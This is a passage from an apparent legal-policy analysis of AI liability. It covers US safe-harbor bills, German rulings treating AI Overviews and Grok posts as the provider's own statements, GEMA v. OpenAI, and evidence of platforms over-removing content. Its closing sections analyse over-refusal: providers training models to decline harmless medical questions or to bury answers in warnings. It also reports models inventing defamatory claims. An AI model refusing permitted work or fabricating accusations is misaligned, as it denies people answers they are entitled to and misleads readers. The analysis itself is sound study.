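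A group of academics and civil society experts supporting the bill told the committee that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to keep up, and that independent specialists could update standards faster. But the committee expected certifiers to compete for developers' business by lowering those standards. The bill's sponsor, a nonprofit called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and estimated that only a handful of organizations could qualify. The trade groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also objected, partly because they thought the scheme excluded industry expertise.

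The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the complete defense with a presumption. Under the May 2025 version, summarized in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), courts would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, but a plaintiff could rebut this with evidence.

The version that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 contains no presumption. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, under which an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Audits remain voluntary. The state has until 2028 to write the rules for designating "independent verification organizations," the new name for the certifiers.

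| Proposal | What the developer must do | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 (never passed) | Publish a protocol and a report, and follow the protocol until release, or use the EU or federal route | No liability for critical harms unless it was reckless or acted intentionally |
| RISE Act, as introduced | Publish a model card and the model's instructions, explain its limits to professionals, and update within 30 days | No liability for errors in licensed professionals' work unless it was reckless or acted willfully |
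| SB 813, March 2025 | Obtain certification from a designated private body | A complete defense to injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Obtain the same certification | A presumption of reasonable care, which the plaintiff can rebut |
| SB 813, as enacted | Have an audit under an identified standard | Evidence that a court can consider |

### Whether a published report is too cheap

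Weil told Munis that SB 3444 offered "near total protection" from liability for extreme events in exchange for "a very weak requirement." Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, also thought the bar was very low, because it would be hard to prove that a developer had caused an AI disaster intentionally. Her objection is a little too strong, since recklessness would also remove the protection, and evidence that a company ignored an engineer's warning might prove recklessness. It would be much harder to prove if the company had never investigated the danger.

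The shield could also reduce spending on safety. In the earlier example of a release that risked $1 trillion of harm, a company under a negligence rule would spend $800 million on a precaution if that freed it from liability. If the disaster met SB 3444's definition, the company would already avoid that liability by publishing and following its protocol. The precaution would reduce its liability only if skipping it was reckless or the company had committed to it in the protocol. The company would therefore have a financial reason to leave expensive precautions out of its protocol.

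Defenders can answer that this is a reason to attach stricter conditions to safe harbors rather than abandon them. A legislature could require an independent auditor to confirm that the developer had followed its protocol. SB 315 contains useful rules for this, including bans on financial ties between auditor and developer and on payment that depends on the audit's result. However, *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that SB 315's audits compare companies with their own standards. A company can therefore pass an audit even if its standards are too weak.

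Outside standards would help with that problem. SB 3261 would have required a large developer to write a plan that, if successful, would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk. A safe harbor could be limited to developers whose auditors confirmed that they had such a plan and followed it. But an auditor deciding what is "unreasonable" would face much the same question as a jury in a negligence case, so the developer would lose some of the predictability that justified the safe harbor. More specific standards, such as a maximum error rate for dosing questions, are easier to check but don't cover dangers that nobody listed.

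The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, opposed SB 813's original defense, arguing that courts can already consider whether a company followed good industry standards. Following good standards helps a company show that it took reasonable care, and a victim can explain why the standards were poor if they were. This gives developers less certainty than immunity would, but a certifier's mistake doesn't end every victim's case.

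Illinois's SB 315 required safety reports and audits without taking away anyone's right to sue, which weakens the argument that governments need to offer immunity to obtain disclosure. That argument is stronger for the RISE Act than for SB 3444, because the RISE Act offers immunity in exchange for system prompts and instructions to human raters, which SB 315 doesn't require developers to publish. But legislators could also require those documents directly, without limiting injured patients' right to sue.

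## Whether an output is the provider's own statement

Section 230 and the hosting rules in the DMCA and the Digital Services Act protect online platforms only for material that someone else supplied. They don't cover a chatbot's answer if it is the provider's own statement, in which case providers have more need for new safe harbors.

Losing safe harbor protection doesn't make a provider liable, but the provider can no longer get a lawsuit dismissed at the start by claiming to be a platform.

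### Two publishers and someone else's scam

In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for a Munich publisher's online shop. The resulting search produced an AI Overview, a summary that a generative model writes above the usual links. It said the company was indeed known for dubious business practices, described subscription traps and a habit of changing names, and advised customers on how to respond. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that mentioned neither the publisher nor its subsidiary, according to PPC Land, a news site about online advertising. The model had confused them with unrelated businesses.

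The publishers' lawyers complained by email on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search eight days later still produced a similar text. The publishers asked the Munich Regional Court I for an injunction, and on May 28 the court granted most of what they requested in LG München I (2026) ("LG" is short for *Landgericht*, or regional court).

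Google argued that it had only displayed what other websites said, which under German law would make it at most indirectly liable. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a search engine that lists links is an "indirect interferer" and has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. A direct interferer, such as a newspaper that prints a false story, causes the violation itself and can't wait for a complaint before acting. Google said the publishers' complaints had not shown an obvious violation, and it pointed to bad reviews from the publishers' customers.

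The court held Google directly liable, partly because the overview used its own words and structure. The overview answered "yes" to the question, sorted the accusations under headings that none of the sources used, and added advice. The court reasoned that Google was responsible for the results because it had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms.

The court gave more weight to the fact that the overview made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. This also left the publishers with nobody else to sue, because the websites had never made the accusations. Under the rules for search engines, Google would have had to act only on obvious violations, and a false claim that two companies are connected is rarely obvious from a complaint.

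Not all of these reasons would apply if an overview accurately summarized a false newspaper article. The victim could sue the newspaper, so there would be no gap in protection. Only the argument about wording and structure would remain, and it is harder to accept as a reason for treating Google worse than a search engine that shows an excerpt from the same article.

### Why the search engine's protection did not carry over

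Germany's Federal Court of Justice limited the liability of search engines in 2018 because people can't use the internet without them and no company could check every page it lists. The Munich judges replied that links already make the internet usable without an AI summary, and that Google could check the summary by comparing it with the pages it was based on.

That check could block many correct answers. An analysis by the start-up Oumi for *The New York Times* found that AI Overviews were correct 91% of the time, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). A filter that blocked every answer the linked pages didn't support would therefore remove more than half of the correct ones, unless Google also found better sources.

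Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline. A publisher is liable for a headline that makes a complete statement by itself, even if the article corrects it. The judges added that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

The court was willing to consider that Google might have to check an overview only after a complaint, but it didn't need to decide this because the publishers had complained twice. It rejected limiting the duty to obvious violations. A later court could therefore accept that overviews are Google's own statements and still give Google a chance to correct them before holding it liable.

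### An order to stop, without damages

The injunction forbids Google to repeat the false claims in such overviews, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers lost on two minor points. One was an alleged connection to a debt collector, which the court did not consider damaging enough to require Google to prove it. Google had already replaced the text with a version that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. But it had not signed a binding promise to pay a penalty if the claims returned, and the court thought the model might generate them again.

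The publishers did not have to show that Google had been careless, because German law allows an injunction without fault. The ruling resembles strict liability in that sense, but it gave the publishers no money for lost customers. To recover damages, they would have to prove their loss and at least negligence. A fine for breaking the injunction also requires fault.

An injunction comes after the first harm, and the provider then has to pay its legal fees and prevent a repeat. Strict liability would cost it much more, because it would have to pay for the first injury too. An injunction therefore gives the provider little reason to look for errors that nobody has complained about, unless it expects many such lawsuits.

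The ruling is also provisional. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* notes that a court would have to examine the dispute again in full proceedings unless Google accepts the result. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reports that Google said in June it would appeal and described the errors as "specific and narrow."

### A different answer in Berlin

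Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court refused to treat the same feature's output as Google's own content. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company complained that AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-style search, named its brands alongside cheaper imitations and linked to the sellers. The court found that users would see the texts as a new format for search results and wouldn't expect Google to create its own content.

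The different results are easy to reconcile because the trademark claim depended on whether Google had used the brand names in its own commercial communication, and even an online marketplace doesn't do that just by letting sellers display a brand. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the cases, adds that the perfume texts stayed close to the linked pages, while the Munich overview contained invented connections.

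The courts' views of control are harder to reconcile. The Berlin judges said that Google had no decisive influence on the answers, because their content depended on what other websites had published. The Munich judges said that only Google could influence the algorithms. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* criticizes the Berlin view because Google chooses the model, its settings and how it structures answers. This criticism is persuasive for invented claims, which come from no website, but weaker for an accurate list of perfume sellers.

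Other German courts have mostly leaned toward the Munich court's view. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview but dismissed the case because the one at issue was not false, PPC Land reports. In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm, an appeal court, found similar responsibility under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, according to Vetrugno. That appeal may produce the Federal Court's first ruling on AI-generated statements.

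### Grok's post about Campact

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers questions publicly from its own account on the social network X. In August 2025, it listed German organizations that supposedly depended on government money and wrote that a large share of the campaign group Campact's funding came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any public money, and the Hamburg Regional Court (LG Hamburg) banned the statement the following month in *Unterlassungsanspruch* ("claim for an injunction", 2025).

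In three short paragraphs on AI, the court reasoned that users would give Grok's answers particular weight because they were presented as based on facts, and that the company had adopted the statements as its own by presenting them on its account. The adoption argument fits a public post better than a private chat, which doesn't appear on a company account. The order is also weak authority on the facts, because xAI had a chance to respond and offered no evidence that the claim was true.

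### Song lyrics and the closest thing to strict liability

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, with web search turned off, and it reproduced much of the lyrics. OpenAI argued that users produced these texts with their prompts, and that a general-purpose model deserved the kind of protection courts had given search engines and platforms.

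The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) rejected both arguments in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), which was decided by a different chamber from the later Google case. The court treated OpenAI as the one making the copies because the company had chosen the training data, designed the models' architecture and trained them, while the prompts supplied none of the lyrics. It accepted that responsibility could shift to a user who provoked an infringing output, but not to one who asked a plain question about a song.

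The court also found that the models themselves contained copies, because they had memorized the lyrics in their parameters. OpenAI would therefore still infringe even if it blocked every request for lyrics. The court ordered it to stop copying the lyrics, both in its models and in ChatGPT's answers, and to disclose its revenue from the infringements. OpenAI must also pay damages, but the amount has not yet been determined.

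Those damages required fault, and the court found OpenAI at least negligent, noting that it had known since 2021 or earlier that its models memorized training data. A provider today could hardly claim to be unaware that models do this.

American copyright law comes even closer to strict liability. A company that copies a protected work infringes even if it took every precaution and believed the work was free to use. If the owner registered the copyright in time, a court can award between $750 and $30,000 per work without proof of loss, though it can go lower for an innocent infringer and higher for a willful one. A songwriter can compare two texts, while the parents in the dosing case must trace an injury back to an answer. Providers still have defenses, especially fair use, which allows some copying without permission, and they can dispute whether they or the user made the copy.

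The Munich ruling on lyrics isn't final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the judges pointed to a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the EU's top court was due to clarify related questions.

### Whether a model "develops" content under Section 230

A company loses Section 230's protection for information it helped to create or develop. American courts often decide whether it did so by asking if it contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court denied immunity to a housing website for requiring users to state their sex and sexual orientation and matching them on that basis. The website remained immune for what users wrote in an open comment box.

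A chatbot that invents an accusation seems to fail this test easily, because the user asked a question and the model supplied the unlawful part. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the statute, said in 2023 that they didn't think it protected such chatbots. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* that year, as Stanford HAI notes, but none of these remarks binds a court.

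Summaries are harder to classify. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man found that Google's search results displayed his name right after the words "indecency with a child." The phrase belonged to a different case listed on the same page, but Google's software had shortened the text so that the phrase and his name seemed connected. A federal appeals court held Google immune because it had only shown an excerpt of someone else's text. The Munich publishers were subject to a similar confusion, but the AI Overview expressed it in a sentence that nobody else had written. An American court could reasonably grant immunity for an excerpt like Google's but deny it for a sentence the AI wrote.

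Henderson, writing for Stanford HAI, thinks a provider might keep a plausible claim to immunity if its system pieces together other people's text, as a search engine does. He warns that this could discourage safety work, because a company that trains a model to follow the company's preferences looks more like the author of the answers. The danger is real for search tools but probably small for chatbots. Chatbots write new sentences with or without safety training, so a provider would gain little immunity by doing less of it.

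OpenAI and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, didn't rely on Section 230 in the two best-known early lawsuits over chatbot outputs, so the courts had to decide those cases on other grounds.

### Walters, Starbuck and Wolf River

In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit about gun laws. It replied that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the case, and he sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.

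The court found that the journalist could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, because he had received warnings about ChatGPT's limitations and soon established that the accusation was false. As a public figure, Walters also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, but the court found that he hadn't shown even negligence. Walters argued that it was careless to release a system known to invent things. The court replied that accepting this argument would impose strict liability, because a company would be liable for its model's mistakes however careful it had been. Walters also admitted that the answer had done him no actual harm.

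The Georgia and Munich courts treated readers' caution very differently. Warnings helped OpenAI in the Georgia case, as they helped the provider in the Hangzhou case, but the Munich court said the overview gave readers no hint that it might be unreliable. TCI Law notes that AI Overviews now end with a small gray warning, but doubts that such an inconspicuous notice would change the result. The readers' situations also differed, since the journalist in the Georgia case had the lawsuit in front of him, while a customer who searches for a company may never look further.

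A better test of American law would be a claim by someone who lost money because readers believed a false answer. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that customers canceled contracts because AI Overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. It wants at least $110 million. If the court treats Wolf River as a private plaintiff, proving negligence may be enough, and proof that Google left the error in place after learning of it would help its case.

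The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta, alleging that its chatbot falsely connected him to the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser on political bias. He then sued Google for at least $15 million over false accusations of sexual assault and other crimes, and Google asked the Delaware court to dismiss the case that November. By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether Google was liable to Starbuck or Wolf River.

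A legislature could not simply remove such plaintiffs' need to prove fault. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability without fault for defamation, at least where the statement concerns a public matter. American courts also rarely forbid a defamatory statement before a full trial, so a quick injunction like the one the Munich publishers won would be hard to get.

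### Outputs as protected speech

Henderson and the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley argue for broader First Amendment protection. They think it probably covers chatbot outputs that resemble speech, because a company may express its own views through the model it trains and because users have a right to receive information. They cite *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request communist propaganda addressed to them before the post office would deliver it.

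The argument about users is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether a machine can have opinions. The Munich court gave an AI-generated opinion less weight than a person's, because an algorithm produced it and it mainly served Google's business. But even speech that the First Amendment protects can lead to damages, as defamation law shows.

Protection from liability would matter most for bad advice. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which were safe to eat, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. A chatbot provider could make the same argument about a wrong medicine dose. But Putnam had published someone else's book, whereas a chatbot's answer has no outside author for an injured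 user to sue.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over conversations that her 14-year-old son, who lived in Florida and died by suicide, had with chatbots on Character.AI. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed it to invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was not ready to decide at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She thought the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. She also let the product claims continue as far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in the conversations.

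Conway left the question open for later in the case, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a higher court could review her reasoning.

A provider that defends an output as its own protected speech may weaken its claim to immunity under Section 230, which covers only information from others. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court reasoned that Section 230 does not protect a platform's recommendations if they are the platform's own expression. A chatbot company that calls an answer its own speech would face the same argument. It could avoid the problem by relying only on its users' right to listen, which doesn't require it to claim the words as its own.

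## Whether liable online platforms remove too much lawful content

Online platforms provide the longest record of how companies behave when they can be held liable for what other people say. The main worry is over-removal, where platforms delete lawful content to avoid legal risk. A liable AI provider might refuse harmless requests for the same reason.

### Takedown requests to Google

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, examined how platforms respond to the removal notices on which the DMCA's safe harbor depends. They surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen platforms and notice senders. They and a team of law students also checked random samples of takedown requests by hand.

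The main sample contained 1,826 of the more than 108 million takedown requests in the Lumen archive from May to October 2013. Google and a few other companies send Lumen the notices they receive. Almost all of the 108 million requests (99.8%) were for Google to remove pages from its web search results, and software had apparently generated every request in the sample.

In 4.2% of the requests, the material plainly did not match the work the sender wanted to protect. Across the full set, that rate would mean about 4.5 million mismatched requests. For example, one request on behalf of the singer Usher targeted a copy of the film *The House of Usher*. One enforcement company sent more than 57,000 requests about file-sharing sites that had shut down months before.

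The reviewers found clear reasons to question 28.4% of the requests. The most common problem, in 15.4% of requests, was that they did not meet the law's basic requirements, usually because the sender had not properly identified the work or the copy. Another 7.3% targeted material that might have been fair use.

A questionable request can still lead to a justified removal, since a sender may describe a song badly but point to a pirated copy of it. More than two-thirds of the requests concerned the kinds of file-sharing and file-search sites that pirates favor. But the reviewers also gave senders the benefit of the doubt in the 26% of cases where they could not examine the material because it was no longer online, treating those requests as valid unless something else was wrong.

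Urban and colleagues cite an overall rate of 97.5% for removal requests granted by Google. If that rate held for the sample, Google would have granted about nine in ten of the questionable requests even if every request it rejected was questionable.

News reports generalized the finding, claiming that almost 30% of all piracy takedown requests are problematic. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, a critical blog post, objects that the sample consists almost entirely of notices to Google. This is a fair objection to the news reports' claim, and the researchers warn against extending their numbers to other services. But the objection doesn't weaken the result for Google's search engine, which handled far more requests than any other service in the archive.

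In a second sample, of 1,732 requests about Google image search, 70.2% were questionable. One person had sent more than half of the requests, all with invalid claims. Without that person's requests, the questionable share was 36.8%.

### Why platforms comply

The interviews help explain the high removal rate. A platform that leaves an infringing copy online may owe up to $150,000 per work. If it deletes a lawful post, the user will probably never sue, and most platforms' terms of service limit what the user could recover. One company described each decision to reject a notice as "betting the company." Four services said they removed everything senders asked them to.

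Only one of the companies and copyright owners in the study received more than a handful of counter-notices from users a year. Many users know little about copyright and find the notice frightening. A user who objects must also give the sender a name and address, then wait at least ten days for the post to return. That delay can matter a great deal. In October 2008, weeks before the US presidential election, YouTube took down several of John McCain's campaign videos after copyright complaints.

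Platforms that received few takedown notices and had loyal users were more willing to question a doubtful notice, and some asked the sender to withdraw it. Their lawyers said that wrongful removals damage the community the service depends on, and that unhappy members can move to a competitor. So even under the same law, how much lawful content a platform deletes depends partly on how much those deletions would hurt the platform.

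### Flawed complaints to seven Indian companies

Dara (2011), in *Intermediary Liability in India*, measured over-removal more directly by sending flawed complaints to seven prominent websites and search engines and observing how they responded. New Indian rules required such companies to act on a complaint within 36 hours to keep their protection from liability. The rules covered material that was "disparaging" or could "harm minors in any way," but defined neither term.

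Dara deliberately made the complaints weak. They did not explain how the material had injured him, and those sent to search engines named whole websites without identifying any illegal page.

| Recipient | Target of the complaint | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Three websites related to gambling | Argued that the rules did not apply to it, then removed every page of all three sites |
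| News site | One reader's comment | Deleted all 15 comments under the article |
| News site | One reader's comment and one of the site's own articles | Deleted the comment and seven others, but kept the article |
| Web portal with a search engine | The same three websites | Rejected the complaint, but the links disappeared anyway |
| Search engine | The same three websites | Removed the links after a week |
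| Shopping site | A brand of diapers that supposedly caused rashes | Refused, and threatened legal action |
| News site | Two comments, one of which Dara had written himself | Deleted both |

Dara counts six of the seven as complying too readily. Five is the safer count, because the portal may have bought its search results from the second search engine. If so, its links disappeared when that company removed them, even though the portal had refused to remove them.

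Some of the deleted material may have been illegal. Two of the three websites offered online gambling, though they also had sections for games of skill such as chess. The third published only papers on the mathematics of gambling. The clearest over-removal was on the news sites, which deleted readers' arguments about whether India should legalize gambling and about violence at political protests. Two of these sites deleted many comments that Dara had not complained about.

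The test shows that companies removed lawful speech after weak complaints, but not how much of that removal the new rules caused. Dara did not send the same complaints to companies that faced no liability, and some companies may delete anything potentially troublesome even without it. The 36-hour deadline doesn't seem to have been the main reason for the removals, since one search engine took five days to reply and another took a week to act. Seven companies are also too few to estimate a rate for the whole industry.

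Google benefits from narrow liability, so it has an interest in how people read both studies. It helped fund the American study, and Dara did his research on a Google fellowship. Urban and colleagues say their funders did not direct the work or see the results before publication.

### FOSTA and the market for sex ads

FOSTA, a US law of April 2018, removed part of Section 230's protection, exposing platforms to certain lawsuits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking. It also created a threat much more severe than a claim for damages by making it a federal crime to run a platform with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Aggravated cases, which involve the prostitution of five or more people or reckless disregard of trafficking, carry up to 25 years in prison.

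Craigslist, the classified-ads site, closed its entire US personals section within days of Congress passing the bill in March. It said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. The section had carried ads for paid sex, but also lawful ads from people looking for a date.

On April 6, federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for sex ads, and FOSTA took effect five days later. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concludes that nobody can separate the two events' effects on the market. Many owners of similar sites shut down or suspended their American operations, while others moved their sites overseas, mostly to Europe. Craigslist's decision is easier to attribute to FOSTA because it came before the seizure.

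Prosecutors rarely charged the new crime. By March 2021, they had brought one case for the aggravated offense, against the owner of the site CityXGuide. They had charged the basic offense in an earlier case, but the judge acquitted the defendant of it. One person had sued for damages under the new provision, and the court dismissed the suit. Officials told GAO that the law was still new and that older charges, such as money laundering, already worked well. From 2014 through 2020, prosecutors brought at least 11 cases against people who ran such sites.

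A small number of prosecutions doesn't prove that platforms overreacted, since a law that deters violations leaves fewer to prosecute. But *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* (Goldman, 2022) describes research by Helen Shuxuan Zeng, Brett Danaher and Michael D. Smith, who found that the number of sex ads soon recovered after the shutdowns and that the market moved mainly to offshore sites that could still reach Americans. GAO reports that the FBI became much less able to find victims and traffickers after Backpage closed. Backpage had generally answered the FBI's legal requests, whereas getting evidence from a foreign site can take months or years.

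Research on sex workers suggests wider losses. In a 2024 survey of 440 sex workers, almost 80% had lost an account on at least one platform, including social networks, dating apps and payment services, according to Senator Warren's office. Among those who had lost accounts, workers who were non-white, disabled or gender-expansive were more likely to report losing income and safety, according to CUNY SPH's *Deplatforming puts sex workers at risk, study says* (2024). Hacking//Hustling's *Erased*, a study led by sex workers, compared people who worked online with those who worked mainly on the street. Most of the street-based group reported no direct effect from the law, according to the Daily Dot.

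That difference makes sense if the harm came from losing websites. But the survey doesn't show how many of those accounts the platforms would have closed anyway under their own rules on sexual content. Prostitution is illegal in almost all of the United States, so deleting an ad for it isn't over-removal, though closing a sex worker's dating profile or payment account may be. The evidence that FOSTA led platforms to remove lawful content is strong for Craigslist's personals but weaker for the accounts in the survey.

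### Deadlines and fines in Germany

From January 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, applied in full to social networks with more than two million users in the country. After a complaint, a network had 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content and usually seven days to remove other illegal content. Fines could reach €50 million, and the law set no penalty for deleting too much. Critics predicted that networks would delete almost anything that users complained about.

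The networks' first transparency reports, for the first half of 2018, did not support this. YouTube removed about 27% of the roughly 215,000 items reported to it, and Twitter acted on about 11% of roughly 265,000. Facebook received complaints about only 1,704 items, partly because its complaint form was hard to find, and removed about 21% of them. In 2019, German authorities fined Facebook €2 million for incompletely reporting the complaints it had received.

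A low removal rate doesn't rule out over-removal, because most of the complaints may have been baseless. The networks also judged content by their own rules, which ban some speech that German law allows. If fear of the law led a network to apply those rules more strictly, the extra deletions would look like ordinary moderation. The German government's evaluation in 2020 found no clear evidence of widespread over-removal, but nobody outside the companies could inspect most of the deleted posts. The EU's Digital Services Act replaced most of the law in 2024.

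How NetzDG imposed fines may explain why the worst predictions about it did not come true. It fined networks for routinely mishandling complaints, so a single wrong decision about a post brought no fine. Under American copyright law, a single wrong decision can cost $150,000. An AI rule that penalized poor safety systems rather than each bad answer might likewise give providers less reason to refuse requests.

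### Paying to win

Like the provider in the dosing example, a platform can lose money on a lawsuit it wins. Suppose a lawful restaurant review earns a website $1, and defending it in court would cost $100,000 even if the website were certain to win. The website does better by deleting the review if the chance of a lawsuit is more than one in 100,000. If a judge would dismiss the case early, reducing the cost to $10,000, that threshold rises to one in 10,000.

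For this reason, Section 230's supporters care about how soon it ends a case. In its 2008 Roommates.com decision, a federal appeals court warned against making websites face "death by ten thousand duck-bites," meaning a long series of weak lawsuits. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) cites the phrase in attacking a recent decision by the same court.

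That decision came in thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other services addict young users. A trial judge ruled that Section 230 blocked some claims but let others continue. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, appealed immediately, and TikTok joined the appeal.

American courts normally make the losing side wait until the whole case is over before it appeals. They make a few exceptions, including when the law gives a defendant the right to avoid a trial altogether, because an appeal after the trial would come too late to protect that right. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel held on August 10 that Section 230 gives no such right. It offers "a defense to liability—not immunity from suit," so Meta must wait until the case is over to appeal.

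Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 lawsuits can now go forward. The appeals court did not decide whether Section 230 covers the remaining claims, and the trial judge may still reconsider that question. If she is wrong to let the claims proceed, Meta may have to pay for years of evidence-gathering and a trial before a higher court can correct her.

Meta can afford this, but many smaller services can't. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services will take down more of their users' speech to avoid such costs. EPIC, the privacy group that helped write the People-First Chatbot Bill, explains that defendants have to wait to appeal because they could otherwise appeal every ruling as it came, which could drag out a case and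 make it more expensive for everyone, including the people suing them.

Cope's worry is reasonable, but the ruling changes less than its critics suggest. Trial judges can still dismiss weak cases at the start. The Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, has refused these early appeals since 2016, and the Ninth Circuit had never directly decided that it allowed them. The extra legal costs fall on platforms whose trial judge wrongly lets a case continue. It is too soon to know whether platforms have deleted more content as a result.

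In the ruling, the judges contrasted Section 230 with laws in which Congress explicitly promised immunity from suit, such as a statute that protects the makers of vaccines and drugs in a public health emergency. An AI safe harbor that only says a developer "is not liable" could therefore leave a careful developer paying for a full trial in federal court before it could appeal. To prevent that, the legislature would have to write immunity from suit explicitly into the law.

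### How far the comparison with AI models goes

A platform loses little by deleting one post, because someone else wrote it and millions of others remain. A company may defend its own work harder. In Dara's test, one news site deleted eight readers' comments about gambling but defended its own article on the subject as a legal discussion of a public issue. Only the shopping site, which had a product to sell, refused outright.

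This is weak evidence because the two complaints differed: Dara called the comment gambling-related but the article "disparaging." He also later judged the test flawed, because the takedown rules did not cover a site's own articles, so the site would gain no protection by deleting one. But the result fits his broader finding that companies spend their lawyers' time on the content that matters most to their business.

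A chatbot's answers, taken together, matter to its provider as much as a newspaper's articles do, because a provider that refused every question would have no product. But a single answer about a medicine dose may earn the provider two cents, about as much as a news site earns from a reader's comment. Providers are therefore likely to defend answering questions in general while giving up topics that bring in little money and a lot of legal risk.

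A refusal can cost a chatbot provider more than the revenue from the lost answer, because the person who asked sees the refusal and may leave, whereas a platform's readers rarely notice a missing post. Suppose a chatbot subscription brings in $240 a year, and one refusal in 1,000 leads a customer to cancel. Each refusal then costs the provider an average of 26 cents, including the two cents it would have earned from the answer. In the dosing example without the database check, a strictly liable provider expects to pay 50 cents per answer, so it would still refuse. If one refusal in 400 led to a cancellation, each refusal would cost 62 cents, and the provider would answer.

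Competition puts less pressure on providers if they all face the same liability, since a customer who leaves may get the same refusal elsewhere. Free users also have no subscription to cancel. Some people might turn to foreign services that American courts can't easily reach, as happened with sex ads after FOSTA.

Providers also have more choices than platforms. A platform can label a post or show it to fewer people, but it can't correct someone else's mistake. A provider can have its model look up the dose, quote the official label or ask how much the child weighs, which can reduce the risk and improve the answer. But a provider can also make the answer worse by having the model add so many warnings that the dose is hard to find, or only tell the father to call a doctor, and these responses would not be counted as refusals.

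The timing of liability gives model providers a stronger reason than platforms to be cautious. A platform can learn from a copyright notice which file to remove, but a model provider gets no warning before its model first gives a wrong dose, and withdrawing the answer afterwards doesn't cancel its liability for the injury. The provider therefore has to decide in advance how the model will treat a whole class of questions. If it trains the model to decline questions about children's medicine, the model will also turn away the great majority of parents, who would have received a correct answer.

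For that reason, over-refusal could spread further than over-removal, even though each refusal hurts the company more than a deleted post does. Over-refusal is at least easier to study, because a researcher can put the same harmless question to many models and record which ones refuse, whereas deleted posts usually disappear before anyone outside the company can judge them.

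## Whether liability makes models refuse more

China has the strictest content rules of any large AI market, so if law makes models refuse, the effect should be easiest to see there. Article 9 of the *Interim Measures* for generative AI, which took effect on August 15, 2023, makes a provider responsible "as a producer of online information content," according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The company therefore answers to regulators for a forbidden statement much as if its own staff had written it.

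The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. The government dropped the draft's fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but it can still punish violations under other laws. Any service that could shape public opinion or help people mobilize must pass a security assessment and register before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. A provider that fails either step can lose the whole market, which is a much bigger threat than damages for one bad answer.

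Providers owe these duties to the state, and a breach does not automatically entitle an injured user to compensation. In the Hangzhou case, the man who sued over a campus the model had invented still had to prove fault. China's experience is therefore evidence of how providers respond to a powerful regulator, but only indirect evidence of how they respond to liability for damages.

### A ceiling on refusals

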